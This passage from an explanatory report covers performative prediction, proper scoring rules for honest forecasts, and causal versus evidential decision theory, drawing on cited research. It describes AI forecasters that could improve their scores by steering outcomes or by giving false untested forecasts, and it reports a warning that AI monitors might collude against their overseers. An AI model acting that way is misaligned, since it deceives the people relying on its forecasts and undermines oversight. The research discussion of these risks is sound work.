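Evidence from real patients is harder to interpret, because withdrawing treatment hides what would have happened otherwise. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* reports that 1,431 of 2,391 comatose patients died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. Experts who reviewed the cases believed that 913 of the 1,431 had had some chance of recovery, but nobody can check that judgment.

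Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, reduced the problem by studying patients whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. The 101 patients, in eight German hospitals, were all still comatose after three days. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. Absent pupil and corneal reflexes are a standard sign of a poor prognosis, yet 5 of the 29 patients with a good outcome who had this test lacked these reflexes in the first week. By the end of the second week, the figure was 1 of 33. No patient with two or more unfavorable signs within 14 days had a good outcome.

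The combined tests therefore seem to predict more than just what the doctors will decide, but acting early on a single sign would be risky. The doctors also knew the results and could still withdraw life support after the fourth week. Goetze and colleagues accept that they cannot fully exclude a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### Trials, exploration and withheld forecasts

The most direct way to measure the effect of a forecast is to choose at random who receives it. For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give some caregivers access to the model and others none, then compare their patients' outcomes. The effect may be small. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an experiment that varied whether judges saw a risk score for each defendant. On average, the score had a negligible effect on decisions, although it made judges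 more lenient toward women.

An agent that chooses its own actions can also randomize them. If the bandit agent pulls the abandoned arm in 5% of 1,000 rounds, it gets about 50 new results. From these it can estimate the arm's payout with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and further exploration makes the estimate more precise. Such exploration does little harm in a bandit problem but may be unacceptable when an action could injure someone.

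Before retraining a model, a designer can set aside a group of people whose treatment the model does not influence, called a holdout set. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for medical risk scores. In the radiotherapy example, 100 patients with fast-growing tumors who were still treated under the old policy would show survival of about 40%, with a standard error of 5 points, so the hospital could see how much the new policy had reduced survival. A larger holdout set gives a better estimate but leaves more people without a useful score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues developed methods for balancing these two effects and demonstrated them on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

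The same idea applies to an AI system that answers questions. Its designers can ask it to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer, and score it only when they withhold the answer. The system then can't improve its score by using its answers to influence events. However, a forecast that would be correct if nobody read it can be wrong once people read it.

Small trials can mislead too. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a worst case in which an app's existing users behave as it predicts while the wider population does the opposite. It proves limits on the resulting error and shows that retraining on the distorted sample can tighten them. It also finds a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

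### Forecasting the result of each response

A designer can also model how the forecast affects the outcome. If the bank tries forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6 on two random groups and sees default rates of 0.3 and 0.5, it can fit the formula 0.2 + 0.5f, where f is the forecast. It can then calculate that a forecast of 0.4 produces a matching default rate, without waiting for retraining to converge. This assumes a straight-line relation. With the threshold rule, trials at 0.6 and 0.8 would not reveal that a forecast below one half cuts defaults to 10%.

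*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) recommends forecasting the outcome separately for each response people might make. Suppose a Covid-19 wave will come unless the government imposes social distancing, which it does only if a forecast puts the chance of a wave above one half. No single forecast can be right, because a forecast above one half prevents the wave and any other forecast lets it happen. But two conditional forecasts, "a wave without distancing" and "no wave with distancing", are both correct whatever the government does.

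Forecasting the outcome conditional on the response works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response and no hidden factor influences both the response and the outcome. A hidden confounder can bias such a forecast, just as it can bias a cloned policy. For example, if officials impose distancing when they have private reports of rising infections, past data may make distancing look useless. When both conditions hold and every response occurs in the data, retraining leads directly to a correct forecast that is stable and optimal.

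### Rewarding honest forecasts

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting what they really believe. Squared error and the logarithmic loss used to train language models both have this property, provided that the forecast does not affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, illustrate what happens when it does. A newspaper's AI system forecasts the probability p of a bank run, and readers respond by withdrawing their money or leaving it. The actual probability is

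p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Three forecasts each match the probability they bring about. The table compares their average squared errors, calculated from the formula, with those of two extreme forecasts.

| Forecast | Actual chance of a bank run | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

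A system that minimized squared error would forecast a bank run with certainty, which would slightly overstate the probability of a run and would probably ruin the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule prevents such inaccurate forecasts in every case. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it caused averaged 0.10, where 0 would be a perfect match.

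For questions with two outcomes, some scoring rules can keep the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, if the forecast's effect has a known limit. But these rules penalize errors near some probabilities vastly more than errors near others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the forecast's error arbitrarily close to zero. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of rules that prevents manipulation in its own model, which also covers only two outcomes.

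Another solution is to train the system so that it never searches for ways to improve its score by influencing the outcome. Repeated retraining does this, because each round fits the forecast to outcomes that have already happened. In the bank example, retraining leads to an honest forecast, which is 10% if the starting forecast is just below 60% and 90% if it is just above. But Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest that an outer layer of selection can bring back the incentive to influence the outcome.

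Boeken and colleagues instead subtract an estimate of the outcome's unavoidable randomness from the error, so a forecaster gains nothing by making the world easier to predict. In the bank example, all three honest forecasts then score 0, and announcing a certain run scores (1 − 0.946)² = 0.003, which is worse. The estimate requires several outcomes produced under the same forecast, and these are easier to get for loans than for a single bank run.

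Conditional forecasts raise a further difficulty because nobody observes the result of an option not taken. Suppose option A succeeds half the time and option B a quarter of the time, and a manager picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an average squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who is truthful about B but claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time makes the manager choose B, and has an average squared error of 0.19. The false claim about A goes untested, like the bandit agent's low estimate of the arm it abandoned. Subtracting the error due to randomness gives both forecasters a score of 0, so lying no longer improves the score, but it still isn't penalized.

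Choosing at random some of the time exposes the dishonest forecaster. If the manager randomly takes the option with the lower forecast one time in ten, and divides each error by the probability of taking that option, the weighted errors average 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44 for the honest forecaster and 0.34 + 0.19 = 0.53 for the dishonest one.

Boeken and colleagues show that if the manager can't randomize, a forecaster paid according to the manager's own results has no reason to steer the manager toward B. But any forecast that ranks A above B earns the same payment, so the forecaster also has no reason to give exact numbers. They therefore add a bonus for accuracy that is too small to outweigh the difference between the two options. To set the bonus, the manager has to know in advance the smallest that difference could be. The evidence for these scoring methods consists of proofs and tests on artificial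 data, so it is not yet known how well they work with real forecasters.

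## When an agent's own action really is evidence

An agent following the interventional policy never counts its own choices as evidence. This is correct only if the action is independent of the hidden facts, given what the agent has observed.

That condition can fail even when the agent has no private information. Someone may have predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. Another machine may be running a copy of the agent, or a different agent may have learned the same habits from the same data. A hidden fact, such as the forecast or the copy's move, then depends on how the agent chooses, so the agent's action is real evidence about that fact.

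The action may still be no evidence about other facts. If a language model guesses that Maxwell wrote a paper, its guess is good evidence that other copies of the model will name Maxwell too, but no evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose an agent plays against a near-copy that matches its choice 90% of the time, whether the agent cooperates or defects.

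Under evidential decision theory, the agent conditions on each action and picks the one with the highest expected payoff:

cooperate: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

defect: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

So the agent cooperates. If the two players' choices match with probability m, the expected payoff is 2m for cooperating and 3 − 2m for defecting, so cooperating is better whenever m is above 75%.

Under causal decision theory, the agent treats its action as an intervention. The near-copy cooperates with some probability q, which the agent's choice does not affect:

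cooperate: 2q

defect: 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q

Defecting scores 1 more than cooperating whatever q is, even against an exact copy. But two exact copies that defect for this reason get 1 each, while two that reason evidentially cooperate and get 2 each.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, reduce the difference to one term. Let e be the outcome and s the hidden state, which here is the near-copy's choice:

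evidential: P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s | a)

causal: P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s)

An evidential agent need not be deluded in the box game, even though these formulas look like conditioning and intervening there. The deluded agent estimated P(s | a) from the choices of an expert who knew where the prize was. An agent that estimated it from its own blind choices would find the prize half the time, and so would predict a prize with probability ½. The two theories disagree only when the agent's own choices correlate with a hidden fact they do not cause.

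### Where each theory does badly

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box and almost always gets the million. A causal agent takes both, because the contents are already fixed and taking both adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds.

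Everitt and colleagues pair this with a case where evidential reasoning does worse. A parasite makes people fond of cats and also gives them unpleasant symptoms. An evidential agent refuses to pet a kitten because petting it would be a sign of infection. Refusing doesn't cure an infection, so the agent only loses the pleasure of petting the kitten.

Defenders of evidential theory often reply that the agent could notice its own fondness for cats, and that petting the kitten would then give it no further evidence about the parasite. This reply works if the parasite influences the choice only through feelings the agent can observe.

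Everitt and colleagues then extended both theories to sequences of decisions. Evidential theory has two sequential versions, because an agent can condition on its next action alone or on its whole plan. Causal theory has only one, because a planned intervention gives no evidence about the present.

| Problem | Evidential, next action | Evidential, whole plan | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | Take one box | Take both |
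| With a contract offered before the prediction | Don't sign; take one box | Don't sign; take one box | Sign; take one box |
| With a chance to look inside first | Don't look; take one box | Don't look; take one box | Indifferent to looking; take both |
| Parasite | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
| Parasite, with a doctor available | See the doctor; don't pet | Skip the doctor; don't pet | See the doctor; pet |

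The contract costs $300,000 and imposes a $2,000 penalty for taking both boxes. The causal agent buys it to change the prediction. The evidential agents avoid looking inside the opaque box because they would take both boxes once they knew its contents. In the last case, a doctor can detect and remove the parasite for a fee. The agent that conditions on its whole plan treats its intention to refuse kittens as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the test. This reasoning comes close to self-delusion. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither causal nor evidential decision theory is the final answer.

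Everitt and colleagues' causal agent intervenes only on the action it is about to take, and still counts its past actions as evidence. They assume that the agent's model of those actions is accurate. If the agent had learned that model from recordings of an informed expert, it would still misread its past actions, as the conditional policy does, so choosing causally at each step is not enough to prevent self-delusion.

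### Separating an action from the rule that produced it

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make the disagreement easier to see by giving the agent's decision and its decision rule separate places in a causal diagram. For Newcomb's problem, the diagram is roughly

rule → decision → payoff

rule → prediction → payoff

An evidential agent conditions on its decision, which reveals the rule and therefore the likely prediction. A causal agent intervenes on its decision. This cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision, so the decision reveals nothing about the prediction.

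A third approach, functional decision theory, intervenes on the agent's decision rule. Changing the rule changes both the decision and the prediction, so the agent takes one box. It does so even if both boxes are transparent and it can see the million, whereas the other two theories have it take both in that case because it already knows what the predictor did.

Against an exact copy, whether cooperation is better depends on what it means to change the rule. If it means changing the program on one machine, the copy is unaffected. If it means changing what the shared source code does wherever it runs, both players change together and cooperation is better. Functional decision theory requires the second reading, which MacDermott and colleagues call logical causation. Meulemans and colleagues object that nobody has yet given a sound mathematical account of what would follow if a fixed program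 had produced a different output.

### Why the dispute continues

Causal theory is appealing because it seems odd to choose an action for anything other than its effects. The usual argument for evidential theory is that its followers end up richer in Newcomb's problem. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards a disposition, which the agent can no longer change by the time it faces the boxes. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favored taking both boxes and 21.3% favored taking one.

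Meulemans and colleagues defend evidential choice for programs that are part of the world they model. In their view, the do-operator suits an agent that acts on a system from outside. A program inside the system is part of the system's natural course, so treating its choice as an outside intervention discards useful information about similar programs.

A causal agent may be able to reach the same decision in another way. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor that simulates the agent. The agent cannot tell whether it is real or simulated. If it gives each possibility a probability of ½, taking one box gains an average of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 over taking both, because taking one box in the simulation causes the predictor to fill that box.

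Cooper and colleagues extend this to less direct forms of prediction and similarity. They prove that, under certain conditions, suitable beliefs about being a simulation always make the best advance policy acceptable to a causal agent. One condition is that the other party's behavior varies smoothly with the agent's policy. Another is that the agent takes seriously that it might be part of a prediction, even when the predictor runs no literal simulation.

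The dispute matters less to a designer who chooses the program in advance. Installing a cooperative program on two machines causes both to cooperate, so causal reasoning also supports installing it. But the designer may not want the systems to cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues warn that AI systems meant to police one another could use this kind of reasoning to collude against their overseers.

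Whoever scores an agent may also partly determine which decision theory its behavior follows. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that maximize a score from an overseer, and found that their behavior can follow either the agent's decision theory or the overseer's, depending on the situation. For example, if an overseer gives cooperation a higher score because it suggests that the copy will cooperate too, even a causal agent will cooperate to get that score.

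### What learning programs do

Many reinforcement learning programs estimate a value for each action from the rewards that followed it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) analyzes how such programs behave when rewards depend on the program's policy as well as its action. This can happen when others know the probabilities with which the program chooses its actions. It resembles performative prediction, with a policy in place of a forecast.

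They prove that such a program can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning that each action it takes is among the best available to an agent following that policy. To see why, suppose the policy settles down. The rewards then settle down too, and the estimated values approach the true averages under that policy. If some action were better than the ones the program was taking, the program would discover this through continued exploration and shift toward that action, so its policy would not have settled.

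Their version of Newcomb's problem shows how much a program can lose this way. Let p be the program's probability of taking only the opaque box. The predictor knows p and fills the box with that probability. Taking one box then earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 5 + 10p. Taking both looks better by 5 whatever p is, so the program learns to do it every time and earns 5, when always taking one box would have earned it 10.

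The result depends on what the predictor knows. In the more common version, the predictor forecasts each action with fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomize unpredictably. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary learning problem. If the predictor is accurate enough, the same program will learn that taking one box pays more.

In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he expects to find the agent. The agent gets 10 for avoiding him and 0 otherwise. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A program that almost always takes its highest-valued action cannot follow that policy, so it can never converge.

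Programs whose action probabilities change gradually with the estimated values can do better. In simulations of a version with unequal payoffs, they converged reliably if their randomness decreased slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which such programs almost surely never converge.

### Agents that evaluate whole policies

An agent can avoid the worse result in Newcomb's problem by assigning values to policies instead of actions. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built agents that do this. Infra-Bayesian agents keep a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to all of them, and choose the policy that does best in the worst case.

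In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box can hold 10 and the transparent box holds 1. With a 90% accurate predictor, always taking one box earns 9 on average and always taking both earns 2. Taking one box is better whenever accuracy exceeds 55%, and the agent consistently chose the better policy above and below that threshold. However, the researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. An ordinary calculation of expected reward over whole policies would have given the same answer.

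Their other experiments test caution about unknown environments. In one, the agent knew only that one arm paid between 30% and 70% of the time and another between 40% and 80%, with rates that could change at every step. It always pulled the second arm, whose rate could never fall below 40%. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary Bayesian agent that considered all the allowed rates equally likely would do the same.

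In another, the arm that usually gave the higher reward could carry a risk of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds had this trap, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4.0%, the same as a Bayesian agent with the right prior. A Bayesian agent that put the chance of a trap at 1% had a rate of 65.0%. When only 1% of worlds had the trap, caution left the infra-Bayesian agent with a median shortfall of 39.6 from the best possible policy, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

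### Agents that include themselves in their model

Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that go further in using their own actions as evidence. Each of an agent's hypotheses covers a whole universe, including the agent's own policy and any other agents. When the agent acts, it learns something about its own policy, and therefore about the policies of agents that may resemble it.

In one example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly without knowing that they are identical, and each cares only about the current round. With the payoffs above, an agent does better by cooperating once it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be a copy. This agrees with the earlier limit of 75%, because a player that is a copy half the time and chooses at random otherwise makes the same choice as the agent 75% of the time.

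Suppose each agent starts with a 10% belief that the other is a copy, and each round of mutual defection rules out half of the other policies it still considers possible. The belief rises to 47% after three rounds and 64% after four, because two unrelated players would rarely match for so long. Both agents therefore switch to cooperation in round five. If their initial belief is too weak, they defect forever.

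The same kind of inference can trap an agent. If it believes that departing from its usual behavior would be evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards, it may never depart from that behavior and so never find out that the belief is false. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic policy can look best to an agent with suitable beliefs of this kind.

The theory guarantees accurate predictions in the long run only if the agent's hypotheses include the true universe. The idealized agents in the paper cannot run on any computer, and Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to violate this condition.

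*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes a version that researchers can train. A sequence model learns to predict actions and observations in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, starting with 200,000 games between random players. To choose a move, the agent uses the model to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favors moves with higher estimated value. If such a model trains on games between similar agents, it may learn that their moves are correlated, and it would then mispredict the moves of an unrelated opponent.

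*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposes measuring how well agents handle such situations by using a set of environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done.

### Would the correlation survive a coin toss?

If a designer finds that an agent's actions correlate with some hidden fact, they can ask whether the correlation would remain if a coin flip determined the action. If it would, the action affects the fact, and the agent can rely on the correlation under either theory.

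If it would not, the designer should check whether the correlation holds when the agent makes its own choices in the usual way. The table compares three cases from this report, with a fair coin.

| How often they match | In the recordings | Agent chooses | Coin chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened box and prize, with an informed expert in the recordings | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent's move and near-copy's move | 90% | 90% | 50% |
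| Opened box and prize, when a stagehand fills the chosen box | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first case, the correlation holds for the expert's actions but not for the agent's, so an agent that relies on it is deluded. In the second, the agent's action is real evidence about the near-copy but has no effect on it. Under either theory, the agent can then reasonably believe that the near-copy probably made the same move. The theories differ only on whether the agent should consider this when choosing.

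The coin flip that assigns the action has to come from outside the system. MacDermott and colleagues note that an experiment of this kind fails if a predictor can foresee which action the experimenter will assign. The test can also fail if copies of a program share a random seed, because their coin flips then come out the same.

Randomizing single actions can also give the wrong answer about a policy. Bell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that chooses each morning at random between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same every day, and careful driving may look clearly better. But if all such cars become known for driving carefully, people may start cutting in front of them, which slows their journeys and removes some of the safety benefit. To measure that effect, the designer would have to randomize the policy itself,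 for example by assigning one style to all the self-driving cars in a town and keeping it long enough for local drivers to learn what to expect.
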